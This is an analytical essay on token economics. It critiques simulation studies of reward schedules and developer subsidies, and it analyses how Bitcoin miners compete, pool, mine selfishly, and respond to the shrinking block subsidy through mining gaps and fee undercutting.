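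In Zhang's charts, the reward also drops abruptly to zero because the pool runs out. This is hard to reconcile with the printed formula. The network starts by paying out 0.27% of the pool each week. If 1/*V* then rises, as it did on average, that share shrinks and the pool should last longer than under the fixed schedule. To pay out the whole pool in one week, *V* would have to reach about 376 times its starting value. Perhaps 1/*V* collapsed in some of the 100 runs because larger rewards lowered it, which raised rewards further. Or the code may differ from the formula. Either way, finding the problem in a simulation is cheaper than finding it in a live network, and it doesn't require an accurate forecast of anyone's behaviour.

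Zhang tried to track profitability in a similar way, but the token price moved so much that the pool emptied quickly and the results were of little interest.

### Stepped rewards and the Lucas critique

Zhang's baseline reward declines smoothly, whereas Bitcoin's drops by half at each cut. A 2020 follow-up to the thesis compared the two patterns, again with 100 runs of 1,040 weeks each. Under the stepped schedule, speculation surged around each cut and use grew more, while the smooth schedule kept the token price steadier. The suggested explanation for the growth was the same virtuous circle.

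This simulation also assumed speculation. The simulated traders knew the schedule in advance, and the modellers made expected supply cuts feed into speculation. The simulation can show how such traders would affect the rest of the economy, but not whether real traders behave like them.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that policymakers can't reliably predict a new policy's effects from behaviour observed under an old one, because people change how they make decisions when the policy changes. Zhang claims to meet this argument, known as the Lucas critique, "head-on" by starting from individual incentives instead of past correlations.

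The equations don't support this. New miners arrive in proportion to current profitability, a relationship Zhang assumes rather than derives from what miners want or expect. Suppose two networks are equally profitable today, but one will halve its reward next week and the other in four years. In Zhang's model, both gain the same number of new miners, although someone buying a machine that takes two years to pay for itself would choose the second.

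In the 2020 comparison, the modellers deliberately held participants' decision rules constant and changed only the reward schedule. This is a sensible way to isolate the schedule's effect if people keep making decisions the same way, but Lucas's objection is that they may not. The simulated miners still react to changes in profitability, and the traders in the 2020 version look ahead to coming cuts, which answers part of the objection, but miners and users don't look ahead. A full answer would require calculating their best choices under each schedule, which Zhang leaves to future work.

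### Insolar's developer subsidy

Insolar, a Swiss company with 80 employees, used cadCAD to help design a real network. It had raised $42 million in a token sale in December 2017 and was preparing to launch a blockchain for businesses. In 2019 it worked with BlockScience, the consultancy that developed cadCAD, to decide how many of its XNS tokens to set aside for people who built applications on the network. *Evidence Based Decision Making in Blockchain Economic Systems* (Laskowski, Zargham and colleagues, 2020) describes two rounds of simulations. Its authors include staff of both companies.

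In the first round of simulations, the designers tried subsidy pools of 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 million tokens, each paying out 0.05% of its remaining balance a day for ten years. They judged success mainly by the dollar price of XNS. Larger pools generally led to higher prices, but with diminishing returns, and the smallest pool slightly lowered the price. The first two or three years seemed to strongly influence later years, so the designers decided to pay the subsidy sooner.

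For the second round, Laskowski and colleagues raised the payout rate to 1% a day and added pools of 10 and 50 million tokens. At this rate, a pool pays out 99.9% of its tokens in the first two years, compared with 31% at the old rate. The 250-million pool now raised the price and did better than any other size, while the advantage of the largest pool shrank. In places, they give the size of this best-performing pool as 200 million. They suggest that the best size lies between 50 and 250 million, but the next larger pool they tested was 500 million, so the best size could just as well be above 250 million.

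Both schedules start with the same pool, but the slow one pays out only 84% of it over the ten simulated years. With a pool of 250 million tokens, the fast schedule gives developers about 40 million more, although they present the improvement as needing no additional resources.

The equations help explain why early payment did well. In *Token Economics in Real-Life*, Kim, Laskowski and colleagues (2019) say that the number of applications grows at a rate that depends on developers' income, and that the modeller chooses the form of that dependence. Income includes all the subsidy developers have received so far, so a token paid in the first month affects growth for the next ten years, while one paid in the ninth year affects growth only in the time that remains. As long as higher income means faster growth, early payment produces at least as many applications on every date as later payment,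 whatever numbers the modeller picks, so the simulation could hardly have found that early payment was bad for the number of applications. The equations don't explain every result, because Kim and colleagues call them simplified and the token price depends on other parts of the model.

The network did not yet exist, so Laskowski and colleagues could not compare the model with its real behaviour. They relied on expert stakeholders to agree that the outputs looked reasonable. They also ran checks, such as confirming that the subsidy pool shrank exponentially, which showed that the code followed its formula but not how developers would respond to money. The clearer benefit came from building the model, which took several weeks of discussion in April and May 2019, because writing code forced the company to settle details that its planning documents had left open.

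The news site The Blockchain covered the network's launch in February 2020. That September, the large exchange Binance (2020) stopped trading Insolar's older token. It objected to the terms for swapping that token for XNS, which diluted existing holders and locked up some of their tokens. The network closed at the end of February 2021, before the planned two years of subsidies were over, so the ten-year projections were never properly tested. The closure doesn't show that the subsidy was a mistake, since a company can fail for many reasons.

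### Language models as miners

In an agent-based simulation, simulated participants follow decision rules, and their combined actions change the conditions they react to. Liu and Schweitzer (2025), in *EconAgentic in DePIN Markets*, let a language model make some of these decisions. They simulate 96 months of an imaginary network of physical equipment. The token price equals the money investors have brought in divided by the number of tokens on sale. The number of users depends only on the number of miners, *N*, through the formula 100 × √(*N*(*N* − 1)/2). With 50 miners, the network has 3,500 users at any service price.

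In one version, miners follow a simple rule, joining when estimated revenue exceeds their cost and leaving when it falls too far below. In the other, a very small language model, GPT-Neo 125M, makes the decision. A typical prompt contains the revenue and the cost, and the model answers yes or no to joining. Liu and Schweitzer argue that such agents can take broader market conditions into account, but the prompts they print contain no information about those conditions, so a much better model would have the same problem.

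They also vary miners' "patience", the number of consecutive signals to leave a miner must receive before leaving. More patience increased the share of miners from outside the founding team and made the token price less volatile. The share of outside miners would probably increase even if the language model's outputs were random. If its output were "leave" half the time, a miner who left at the first such signal would stay for two months on average, and one who waited for three in a row would stay for 14 months.

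The formulas also divide the token reward by the number of miners twice, once in revenue and again in profit. If 100 miners share $1 million of tokens a month, each should receive $10,000, but the printed formulas give $100.

Liu and Schweitzer compare the language model only with the simple rule, which they call a human benchmark although it isn't based on observations of people. Their paper includes market values of real tokens and maps of real data centres, but they leave using empirical data in training to future research.

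### Fitting a model and testing it

Calibration means choosing a model's parameters so that its output matches past data. Validation means checking the model against data not used in calibration. Zhang wanted to use real data but found it poor in quality and hard to collect. It was also unclear what to count as a unit of service on a network such as Ethereum. Zhang did compare five simulated price paths with real cryptocurrency prices by eye and found them broadly similar, especially the third. But the simulated price is mainly a random walk with an upward drift, so the resemblance supports only that assumption and is not evidence of how miners or users respond to the price.

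Some newer work makes more use of records. Sadykhov and colleagues fit rates of token flow to recorded changes in wealth, using groups built from the holdings of individual accounts. They add a group for tokens that the protocol holds and, on Ethereum, one for the address to which programs send tokens to destroy them. The accounts can be grouped in many ways, and the rates depend on the grouping the modeller chooses. Even with the groups fixed, a good fit may not determine the rates. With three groups, the modeller must find three rates, but changes in the groups' shares of wealth between two dates give only two independent numbers, because the shares must add up to 100%. Many sets of rates would fit equally well unless the modeller rules out some flows in advance or uses more dates.

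*A Control Theoretic Approach to Decentralized AI Economy Stabilization* (2026) outlines a planned agent-based simulation that draws on download figures for AI models and past prices of tokens such as Bittensor's. These data would make the simulated swings in demand and price more realistic. Lucas's objection would still apply, because traders set those prices under different rules. A rule change in a live network offers a stronger test. A modeller could fit the model to data from before the change, forecast what miners and users will do afterwards, and compare the forecast with what happened.

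## Bitcoin: how a fixed reward is divided among competing miners

Bitcoin has run since January 2009, so it has the longest record of how miners respond to a reward rule. Every guess at Bitcoin's puzzle is equally likely to succeed, so a miner that makes 1% of the guesses wins, on average, 1% of the blocks and their rewards. In late 2026, a block pays a subsidy of 3.125 bitcoins plus users' fees. Fees added only 0.61% to the subsidy between 14 and 27 November, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). At one block every ten minutes, miners compete for 450 new bitcoins a day.

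### More computing power, the same number of blocks

After every 2,016 blocks, which should take two weeks, the software resets the difficulty, which is the average number of guesses needed to find a block. The 2,016 blocks that ended on 14 November 2026 took 15.4 days, and difficulty fell by 9.13%. The next 2,016 took 13.0 days, and difficulty rose by 7.61%. Chance typically moves the average of 2,016 block times by about 2%, so it explains only a small part of these changes.

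At the new difficulty, a block takes about 620 billion trillion guesses. BTC Mining Markets calculates that a miner making a thousand trillion guesses a second (one petahash per second) can expect 0.000433 bitcoins a day in subsidy, down from 0.000466. The new figure is the network's daily subsidy of 450 bitcoins divided by its total of 1,038,600 petahashes per second.

If every miner doubled its number of machines, each would keep the same share of the reward. Blocks would arrive twice as fast for about a week, until the next difficulty adjustment, and then return to one every ten minutes. Miners would then use twice as much electricity to earn the same 450 bitcoins a day. The ledger would be harder to attack, though, because anyone trying to rewrite it would have to outpace more machines.

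The rule steadies the time between blocks but not miners' income. After the difficulty cut of 14 November, each guess was about 10% more likely to succeed, according to NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Falls 9.13%, Giving Active Miners Some Breathing Room* (2026). But bitcoin's price had fallen from $81,287 to $64,115 over the preceding 15 days, so a guess still earned about 13% fewer dollars than at the start of that period.

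### Miners who switch chains

Adjusting the difficulty every 2,016 blocks works well when computing power changes gradually. In August 2017, some Bitcoin users and miners who wanted larger blocks split off to form Bitcoin Cash, a separate blockchain. It used the same puzzle, so the same machines could mine either chain, and both paid 12.5 coins a block. A miner could compare the two by dividing each coin's price by its chain's difficulty. If a Bitcoin Cash coin was worth a tenth of a bitcoin, a guess earned the same on both chains when Bitcoin Cash's difficulty was a tenth of Bitcoin's.

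Bitcoin Cash started with Bitcoin's difficulty but only a small part of its computing power, so its first 2,016 blocks could have taken months. Its developers had therefore added an emergency rule that cut difficulty by 20% whenever six blocks took more than 12 hours. The cuts compounded, so ten of them left difficulty at about 11% of its earlier level. Difficulty could rise again only at the regular adjustment every 2,016 blocks. Miners moved to Bitcoin Cash when its difficulty was low, quickly mined the blocks that remained before the adjustment, and returned to Bitcoin when difficulty jumped. Blocks on Bitcoin Cash then slowed until the emergency rule cut difficulty again.

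Bitcoin Cash replaced this system on 13 November 2017 with a rule that recalculates difficulty at every block, using roughly the previous day's blocks. By then the network had produced about 25,000 blocks in 104 days, compared with the 15,000 implied by the ten-minute target. Coins per block had stayed on schedule, as the supply theorem guarantees, but coins were issued about 70% faster than planned. The miners had behaved as price takers, moving to wherever a guess earned more. The closed-loop rule caused the faster issuance because it reacted quickly when miners left and slowly when they came back.

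### Why the reward is proportional

Bitcoin's designer could have divided the reward in other ways. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019) treat a reward rule as a function that takes a list of miners' computing power and returns each miner's expected reward, which can't be negative. They ask which rules have four desirable properties.

Symmetry means a miner's reward depends on its computing power, not its identity. Budget balance means the expected rewards add up to the whole block reward. A rule resists Sybil attacks if no miner gains by splitting its power among several accounts. It resists collusion if miners can't all gain by merging and sharing the proceeds in proportion to their power.

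The proportional rule is the only one with all four properties. To see why, suppose one miner has two units of power, two others have one unit each, and the reward is 100 tokens. With four one-unit miners instead, symmetry and budget balance would give each 25 tokens. The two-unit miner can't receive less than 50, or it would split into two accounts and collect 25 on each. It can't receive more than 50 either, or two of the four one-unit miners would merge to get the larger reward. So it receives exactly 50, and by symmetry the other two miners receive 25 each. Chen and colleagues extend this argument to any number of miners by splitting them into one-unit accounts one at a time.

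Two other rules show what goes wrong without these properties:

| Reward proportional to | Two-unit miner | Two one-unit miners together | Two-unit miner after splitting in two | One-unit miners after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Square of power | 66.7 | 33.3 | 50 | 50 |
| Square root of power | 41.4 | 58.6 | 50 | 50 |

If rewards are proportional to the square of each miner's computing power, the small miners gain 16.7 tokens by merging. Larger groups have the same incentive, so miners tend to merge into one. If rewards are proportional to the square root, the large miner gains 8.6 tokens by splitting into two accounts, as in the earlier storage example.

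A weaker form of budget balance lets the network withhold part of the reward. If the designer also requires somewhat stronger protection against collusion, the network must still divide the rest in proportion to each miner's computing power. The fraction it pays out can depend on total computing power but must never fall as that total rises, because otherwise a miner could earn more by switching machines off.

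### How much computing power miners buy

The axioms take each miner's computing power as given, so they don't show how much power miners will buy or who will buy it. Let *R* now stand for the dollar value of a week's rewards, *x*ᵢ for the computing power of miner *i*, *X* for the total, and *c*ᵢ for the miner's weekly cost per unit. The miner's profit is

*R*(*x*ᵢ/*X*) − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ.

A miner that adds a unit of power also increases *X*. Taking the derivative with respect to *x*ᵢ, while holding everyone else's power fixed, and setting it to zero gives

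(*R*/*X*)(1 − *s*ᵢ) = *c*ᵢ,

where *s*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ/*X* is the miner's share. The new unit earns *R*/*X*, like every other unit on the network, but it also reduces what all the existing units earn. A miner that owns 40% of them bears 40% of that loss. A price taker ignores the loss and keeps buying until *R*/*X* equals its cost.

If *n* miners all have the same cost *c*, each has a share of 1/*n*, and the condition becomes

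*X* = *R*(*n* − 1)/(*nc*).

Price takers would together buy *R*/*c*. Two miners who know they affect the total together buy half that amount, ten buy 90% of it and a hundred buy 99%. The price-taking result is therefore a good approximation when there are many miners of similar size. Each miner's profit is *R*/*n*². With weekly rewards of $1,000, each miner makes a weekly profit of $250 if there are two miners, $10 if there are ten and $0.10 if there are a hundred.

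The economist Gordon Tullock studied this kind of contest in 1980, and Arnosti and Weinberg (2018) apply it to mining in *Bitcoin*. Their miners know that they affect total computing power, *X*, but take the value of the reward, *R*, as given. In Pagnotta's *Bitcoin as Decentralized Money* (2018), *R* depends partly on *X*, because more computing power makes the network more secure, which makes users willing to pay more for bitcoins. Arnosti and Weinberg accept that such effects are plausible but leave them out because they think speculation causes most changes in the price.

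### Small cost differences, large miners

When costs differ, the same condition gives each miner a share of 1 − *c*ᵢ*X*/*R*. Suppose three miners have unit costs of 1, 1 and 1.4. Their shares must add up to 1, so *R*/*X* is (1 + 1 + 1.4)/2, or 1.7. The two lower-cost miners each have a share of 1 − 1/1.7, about 41%, and the third has 1 − 1.4/1.7, about 18%. Each miner's profit is *R* times the square of its share, so profits are more unequal than shares. The lower-cost miners each keep about 17% of the reward as profit, and the third keeps about 3%.

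A miner enters only if its unit cost is below *R*/*X*, the amount each unit earns. This leads to Arnosti and Weinberg's main result, that a miner whose costs are 20% lower than another active miner's must have at least 20% of all computing power. The higher-cost miner's unit cost is below *R*/*X*, so the lower-cost miner's is below 80% of *R*/*X*, which puts its share above 20%.

They also give an example in which miners' costs are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. Every miner's cost is less than twice the lowest, yet only seven miners enter, however many others could, and the first two have about two thirds of the computing power. Free entry doesn't reduce this concentration, because newcomers with higher costs would lose money. The large miners don't expand to take the whole reward, because each new machine would reduce the earnings of the machines they already own.

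Economies of scale have a similar effect even if all miners face the same prices. Suppose doubling a miner's spending buys 2.14 times as much computing power, making each unit about 7% cheaper. Under Arnosti and Weinberg's formula, there can then be at most 11 miners. Bulk discounts on machines and cheaper cooling can both produce such savings.

These examples assume that a miner can buy any amount of power at the same unit cost. In reality, a site with cheap electricity has a limited supply, which leaves room for miners elsewhere. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) reports that the United States had 37.5% of Bitcoin's computing power in the first quarter of 2026 and Russia had 16.4%, but each country contains many owners. *BitFuFu's October Bitcoin Mining Output Falls Despite Steady Hashrate* (NewsBTC, 2026) reports that the mining company BitFuFu managed about 19,500 petahashes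 per second in October. This was roughly 2% of the network, and some of it may belong to customers. For an owner of that size, the return on an extra machine is only 2% lower than a price taker would assume.

### Why miners join pools

A miner with one petahash per second would find a block about once every 20 years on average, and would have a 37% chance of finding none in the first 20. Few people want income that irregular. According to EconoTimes' *Independent Bitcoin Miners Find 41 Blocks So Far in 2026* (2026), independent miners had found only 41 blocks in 2026 by 28 November. Roughly 48,000 blocks were found in total over the same period.

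Most miners join a pool instead of mining alone. The pool's operator sends members work, and they send back partial solutions. These are guesses that come close enough to a full solution to show how much work each member has done. The operator pays members in proportion to this work. Some pools pay a fixed amount for each unit of work whether or not the pool finds a block, so the operator bears the risk.

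Chen and colleagues prove that pools are hard to avoid when miners dislike risk. Suppose a rule gives each block's whole reward to one random winner, and two equal miners each have a 10% chance of winning. If the rule resists Sybil attacks, a single miner with their combined power must have at least a 20% chance, since otherwise that miner would gain by posing as two. The pair can therefore merge and each take half the reward at least 20% of the time, which makes their income steadier and, on average, no lower. A network could remove this reason for pooling by counting partial solutions itself and splitting every block reward among the miners who found them, but Bitcoin doesn't do this.

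Five pools find about four fifths of all blocks, as two snapshots from Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* show:

| Pool | Mid-May 2026 | Early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry USA | 31.6% | 26.6% |
| AntPool | 15.3% | 21.0% |
| F2Pool | 11.3% | 16.4% |
| SpiderPool | 10.7% | 7.0% |
| ViaBTC | 9.1% | 9.8% |

Each snapshot covers about a week of blocks, so luck alone can move the larger shares by a percentage point or two, but the changes in Foundry's and AntPool's shares are probably too big to be chance.

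A pool's share comes from many owners. Foundry serves mining and hosting companies across North America, while AntPool belongs to Bitmain, the dominant maker of mining machines, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Pools for 2026*. Members generally keep their own machines and can point them at another pool. Foundry doesn't decide how many machines its members buy, so its 26.6% doesn't belong in the contest formula. But the operator usually chooses which transactions go into a block and which chain the members extend, so the pool acts as one large miner in those decisions.

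### Who builds the blocks

The number of named pools may overstate the number of independent operators. b10c.me's *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (2025) describes several smaller pools whose proposed blocks closely resemble AntPool's. It assumes that these pools pass AntPool's work to their own members under their own names. On that assumption, AntPool and its associates had about 40% of the network's computing power in the first half of 2024, and six groups produced more than 95% of blocks in early 2025.

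Kumar (2026), in *Who Sets Bitcoin's Mempool Policy?*, tested this grouping by looking at when pools changed their policies. In July 2025, eight associated pools began accepting transactions with lower fees within 11 days of AntPool doing so. This is weak evidence of copying, because most other pools made the same change that month.

The result was clearer for a newer type of transaction, which required a software upgrade. AntPool began including these transactions in June 2025, but seven of the eight associated pools never did. Six of those seven, excluding Luxor because its membership of the group is the least certain, mined 9,110 blocks, none of which contained such a transaction. If the six had behaved like the rest of the network, about 1,835 of those blocks would have contained at least one.

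Kumar concludes that these pools use the same older software, or at least similar software. This supports a link among them but makes it less likely that they simply relay AntPool's current blocks. AntPool may run old and new software side by side, which would explain both facts. If one operator does control the whole group's blocks, it had a share of about 32% in early October, compared with 21% for AntPool alone, and was larger than Foundry.

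### Selfish mining

The protocol tells miners to publish each block as soon as they find it and to extend the longest chain. Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer showed that a large enough miner can earn more by keeping blocks secret, a strategy they called selfish mining. *Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining* (Mueller-Frank, Pan and Tamuz, 2026) explains how it works.

The selfish miner finds a block, hides it and starts on the next one, while everyone else keeps working from the last public block. If it finds a second block before the others find their first, it waits until they find one and then publishes both. Its chain is now the longest, so the other miners switch to it, and the block they just found earns nothing. If the others find a block while the selfish miner has only one hidden block, it publishes that block at once, and the two blocks compete until someone extends one of them.

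Selfish mining is profitable if the miner's share of computing power is above (1 − *γ*)/(3 − 2*γ*), where *γ* is the fraction of other miners who build on its block in a tie. The threshold is one third if none of them do and one quarter if half of them do. If all of them do, selfish mining is profitable for a miner of any size.

The profit comes from the difficulty adjustment. Suppose a selfish miner has 30% of the mining power and half of the other miners build on its block in a tie. Of every 1,000 blocks found, about 258 of its own and 531 of the others' end up in the chain, compared with 300 and 700 if it follows the protocol. At first, then, it earns 14% less. But the chain grows more slowly, so after 2,016 blocks the software cuts difficulty by about a fifth. The chain then returns to its normal rate, and the selfish miner has almost 33% of the blocks instead of 30%. If it starts right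 after an adjustment, it falls behind for 18 days and needs about another four weeks to make up the loss.

Foundry's share is above the one-quarter threshold, and AntPool and its associates together hold close to one third. *Mining Power Destruction Attacks in the Presence of Petty-Compliant Mining Pools* (2025) finds that selfish mining is more likely to succeed when the remaining mining power is spread over many pools. A plausible reason is that the pool that found the competing block will keep extending it, and a small pool adds little power to that branch.

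Even so, Mueller-Frank and colleagues report that observers have seen little selfish mining on Bitcoin in more than 16 years. The profit calculation counts only a miner's share of blocks. It leaves out the risk that members will notice and leave the pool, or that the price of bitcoin will fall if people lose confidence in the network. Owners of expensive machines that can only mine have good reason to worry about the price. The evidence of selfish mining is stronger on smaller chains. A 2024 study by Li, Campajola and Tessone found patterns consistent with it on several of them, especially Monacoin and Bitcoin Cash.

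Mueller-Frank and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no change to Bitcoin's rules for valid blocks. Miners would stay on their current branch unless a competing one became longer by some fixed number of blocks, so a selfish miner could no longer wipe out other miners' work with a lead of one. They prove that if this number is large enough, no miner with less than half the computing power can gain by deviating when everyone else follows the new strategy, but they haven't calculated how large it must be. Waiting for a long lead would slow recovery from the accidental splits that occur when two miners find blocks at nearly the same time, so they suggest settling one-block splits at random. No such strategy works against a miner with more than half the computing power, because that miner can ignore everyone else's blocks and still build the longest chain.

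## Bitcoin: what miners do as the block subsidy shrinks

Bitcoin's subsidy fell to 3.125 bitcoins a block in April 2024 and will halve again in 2028. It will end around 2140, and by then users' fees must pay for all mining. Between 11 July and 3 October 2026, fees averaged 0.0211 bitcoins a block, or only 0.67% of miners' revenue, according to Kılıç and Akar. At the average price of $72,424, a block paid about $226,000 in subsidy and $1,500 in fees.

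So far, a rising price has made up for the halvings. Figures in *Addressing the Diminishing Block Subsidy*, an online discussion among Bitcoin developers and users from June to September 2026, put the subsidy at about $59,000 a block in June 2020, just after the third halving, and $182,000 in May 2024, just after the fourth. To keep the subsidy's dollar value steady, the price has to double every four years, which means growth of about 19% a year:

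| Halving | Subsidy (bitcoins per block) | Price that keeps the subsidy at $226,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.125 | $72,000 |
| 2028 | 1.5625 | $145,000 |
| 2032 | 0.78125 | $290,000 |
| 2036 | 0.390625 | $579,000 |
| 2040 | 0.1953125 | $1,159,000 |

Transaction fees haven't kept up with bitcoin's price. Over the past decade the price rose about 180-fold, while the fees in a block fell from about 0.28 bitcoins to 0.02, so in dollars they rose only from roughly $110 to $1,500.

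### The mining gap

The subsidy is available as soon as the previous block is found, but fees build up only as users send transactions. A miner who finds a block takes the best-paying waiting transactions, so at first few fees are left for the next block. *Security of diminishing block subsidy* (Carlsten, Kalodner and Narayanan, 2015), a workshop talk, described the reward *t* minutes after the previous block as *b* + *at*, where *b* is the subsidy and *a* is the rate at which fees arrive. *On the Instability of Bitcoin Without the Block Reward* (Carlsten, Kalodner and colleagues, 2016) analyzed how this affects miners once *b* is gone.

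Suppose the network's machines use $1,000 of electricity a minute and take ten minutes on average to find a block, so a block costs an average of $10,000 in electricity. Fees arrive at $1,200 a minute. Each miner's share of the electricity bill equals its chance of winning, so every miner can expect to cover its electricity costs once the reward reaches $10,000. A $12,000 subsidy exceeds that amount immediately, but without a subsidy, fees take 8 minutes and 20 seconds to reach it. Until then, miners save money by switching off, which creates an idle period called the mining gap.

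Blocks now take more than 18 minutes on average, so the software makes the puzzle easier. A block then costs less electricity, and miners start sooner. The network settles when the gap, *g*, and the mining time add up to ten minutes and the waiting fees just cover the electricity:

1,200*g* = 1,000(10 − *g*).

The gap is then about 4.5 minutes. A subsidy of $3,000 would shorten it to 3.2 minutes, and one of $10,000 would remove it.

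Miners who switch off during the gap to wait for fees save electricity, but they make the ledger easier to attack. Someone who wants to reverse a payment has no reason to wait for fees and can keep mining throughout. In the example, such an attacker can match the pace of the other miners with about 35% of all computing power, instead of 50%.

### Why cheap machines make the gap longer

In the example, miners collect an average of $12,000 in fees per block and spend about $5,500 on electricity. That margin attracts more machines, which makes the puzzle harder. Each machine then earns less per minute, so its owner waits for more fees before starting it. Kılıç and Akar prove that as the number of machines grows without limit, this wait grows to fill the whole ten minutes between blocks.

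The cost of owning machines prevents this, because owners pay it even while the machines are idle. Suppose the original machines cost $500 a minute to own. Under free entry, the network settles with 20% more machines and a gap of five minutes. If owning them costs only $50 a minute, it settles with 4.8 times as many machines and a gap of eight minutes:

| Cost of owning the original machines | Machines (original = 1) | Gap | Electricity per block | Ownership cost per block |
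|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 a minute | 1.2 | 5 minutes | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| $50 a minute | 4.8 | 8 minutes | $9,600 | $2,400 |

An attacker needs a third of all computing power in the first case and a sixth in the second. The second case takes 60% more machines, but each one costs a tenth as much to own.

The same reasoning gives a simple test for Bitcoin. Under free entry, miners' total costs equal their revenue. If electricity makes up 60% of costs, which is Kılıç and Akar's main estimate, there is no gap as long as at least 60% of an average block's revenue is available as soon as mining starts. They estimated this share from how fees grew with time in 737 blocks that miners found soon after the previous one. For 2026, the share is more than 99% with the subsidy and would be about 22% without it.

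If the price and fees stay at their 2026 levels, a gap appears in the model in 2056 and reaches 2.4 minutes by 2070. If fees grow by 10% a year, it appears in 2044 because fees overtake the subsidy sooner. These dates depend heavily on the pattern of fees. During the congestion of early 2024, about half of fee revenue was available at the start, which would delay the gap if it persisted.

Assuming free entry may also be too optimistic for the years just after a halving, when owners keep running machines they have already paid for. Miners spend $133,000 to $140,000 on electricity every ten minutes, and a new block pays about $227,000 from the start. If bitcoin's price doesn't rise and nobody scraps machines, the 2028 halving cuts that starting reward to about $113,000, and Kılıç and Akar calculate a mining gap of 1.6 minutes. If the price rises by 10% a year, the gap appears after the 2032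 halving instead.

### Large miners and unstable difficulty

*Mind the Gap in the Mining Game* (Kim and Seo, 2024; published in *Quantitative Finance* in 2026) models a few miners who each know that they affect the outcome, unlike the price takers in Kılıç and Akar's model. In equilibrium, each miner starts mining at a chosen time and continues until someone finds a block. Larger miners start later because they are more likely to collect the fees that build up while they wait.

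To prevent a gap, the reward available at the start must cover the electricity cost of a block plus an extra amount. The extra amount is the average fees that arrive before the next block, multiplied by the ratio of the largest miner's computing power to everyone else's combined. In the example, $10,000 was enough for tiny miners. If the largest miner has 30% of the computing power, the required reward is $10,000 + (30/70) × $12,000, or about $15,100. Kim and Seo treat mining pools as the players, which probably overstates the effect, since members usually decide when to run their own machines. For an owner with 2% of the network, the required reward is only about $10,200.

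Mining gaps give miners another reason to merge. Two miners who merge lose nothing if they keep their old starting times, and they may earn more by starting later.

More worryingly, Kim and Seo find that a gap can make the difficulty adjustment unstable. Suppose the subsidy is $9,000, fees arrive at only $100 a minute and electricity costs $1,150 a minute. The network could settle into a two-minute gap followed by eight minutes of mining. But if the puzzle becomes 5% easier, the gap disappears and blocks arrive every 7.6 minutes. The software then makes the puzzle harder, which raises the electricity cost of a block to $11,500. Miners now wait 25 minutes for fees to build up, and blocks take 35 minutes. The next adjustment makes the puzzle 3.5 times easier, and blocks arrive in under three minutes. After that, the network alternates between these two speeds.

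With identical miners, this happens when the subsidy is too small to prevent a gap but still larger than the fees that arrive in ten minutes. It could therefore start well before the subsidy reaches zero. Real swings would probably be milder because miners with different electricity costs wouldn't all start at once. Kim and Seo found no deliberate pauses in Bitcoin mining in 2022 and 2023.

### Undercutting

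Without a subsidy, some blocks would be worth far more than others. About 10% of blocks arrive within a minute of the previous one, and 5% take more than half an hour. If fees arrive steadily, each of these slow blocks collects at least 30 times as much in fees as a fast one. Carlsten and colleagues realised that miners might then try to replace a high-fee block instead of building on it.

In what Carlsten and colleagues call undercutting, a miner tries to replace another miner's block with one that leaves more fees for the next miner. Suppose a miner publishes a block that takes $50,000 in fees and leaves $2,000 waiting. A rival who builds on this block can earn $2,000. The rival can instead build a competing block in the same position, take $27,000 of the $52,000 and leave $25,000. If the rival succeeds before anyone extends the original block, the two branches are equally long. Under the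 protocol, miners should extend the block they saw first, but the next miner can earn $25,000 on the rival's branch and only $2,000 on the other. If the next miner extends the rival's branch and the original block is abandoned, its miner earns nothing from it.

Other miners can undercut the rival in turn by leaving even more fees unclaimed. Tang and Zhang (2023) explain in *Transaction Fee Mining and Mechanism Design* that if miners are tiny and each takes a fixed fraction of the available fees, competition drives that fraction towards zero. Carlsten and colleagues did find a more complicated fee-sharing rule that is an equilibrium, but in some of their simulations profit-seeking miners ended up undercutting one another.

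A miner can also replace a block and keep all the fees, which Bitcoin developers call fee sniping. Because this leaves no fees to attract other miners to the new block, the sniper usually has to find two blocks in a row. A miner with 20% of computing power has a 4% chance of doing this, compared with a 20% chance of finding the next block. Sniping is therefore profitable if it offers more than five times the fees waiting for the next block. Tang and Zhang's formula implies 25 times, but only because it treats an honest miner as certain to collect the waiting fees.

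Two features of Bitcoin limit these attacks. Blocks have a maximum size, so at busy times they leave plenty of fees for the next miner. Users can also mark a transaction as invalid before a given block number, which stops a rival from moving it into a replacement for an earlier block. In 2026 the subsidy is a stronger deterrent than either, because a miner would risk losing a $226,000 subsidy to compete for about $1,500 in fees.

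### Evidence from the 2024 halving

In *Bitcoin After Block Rewards*, a thesis at Texas A&M University, Lee (2026) looked for signs that miners misbehaved more after the 2024 halving. Lee scored each block by comparing its revenue with what the best-paying public transactions would have brought in. A low score means the miner passed over some of those transactions, perhaps in return for a private payment. In 100,001 blocks from May 2023 to March 2025, low scores became more common for short periods, mostly when demand was unusual, but Lee found no lasting rise after the halving.

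This is weak evidence about undercutting, since an undercutter's block could be hard to tell from one whose transactions were poorly chosen. The score also wouldn't reveal whether a miner had held back a block for a few seconds. The evidence covers only a period when the subsidy was at least 3.125 bitcoins.

Lee then simulated the same blocks without a subsidy. A deviating miner delays publishing a block by one second, which gives others slightly more time to find a competing block. The delay is profitable if it adds at least *e*^(1/600) − 1, or 0.17%, to the block's reward. When Lee offered miners a gain of 0.17%, they deviated in more than 70% of blocks.

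The 0.17% depends only on the one-second delay and the ten-minute block time, so it is the same with or without a subsidy. At 2026 values, the gain needed to justify the delay is about $380 with the subsidy and $2.50 without it. Lee assumes that such gains exist and doesn't measure how often miners would find them. The result shows that smaller gains could tempt miners without the subsidy, but it can't be used to predict how many would deviate. Lee also treats 50% as the danger level, but that threshold comes from proofs about attackers' share of computing power, and a miner who publishes a second late isn't necessarily attacking the ledger.

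### Raising more from fees

Some proposals try to increase fees without creating extra coins. One is a fee floor, a minimum price for every transaction. In Kılıç and Akar's model, raising the lowest fees shortens the gap because miners can collect them immediately. Lee tested a floor together with a base fee, a minimum price that rises when blocks are full. Every version with a base fee kept deviation below 50%. But Lee used past transactions, so the test couldn't account for users leaving when prices rose. The remedy also works only if miners receive the money, and Ethereum burns its base fee.

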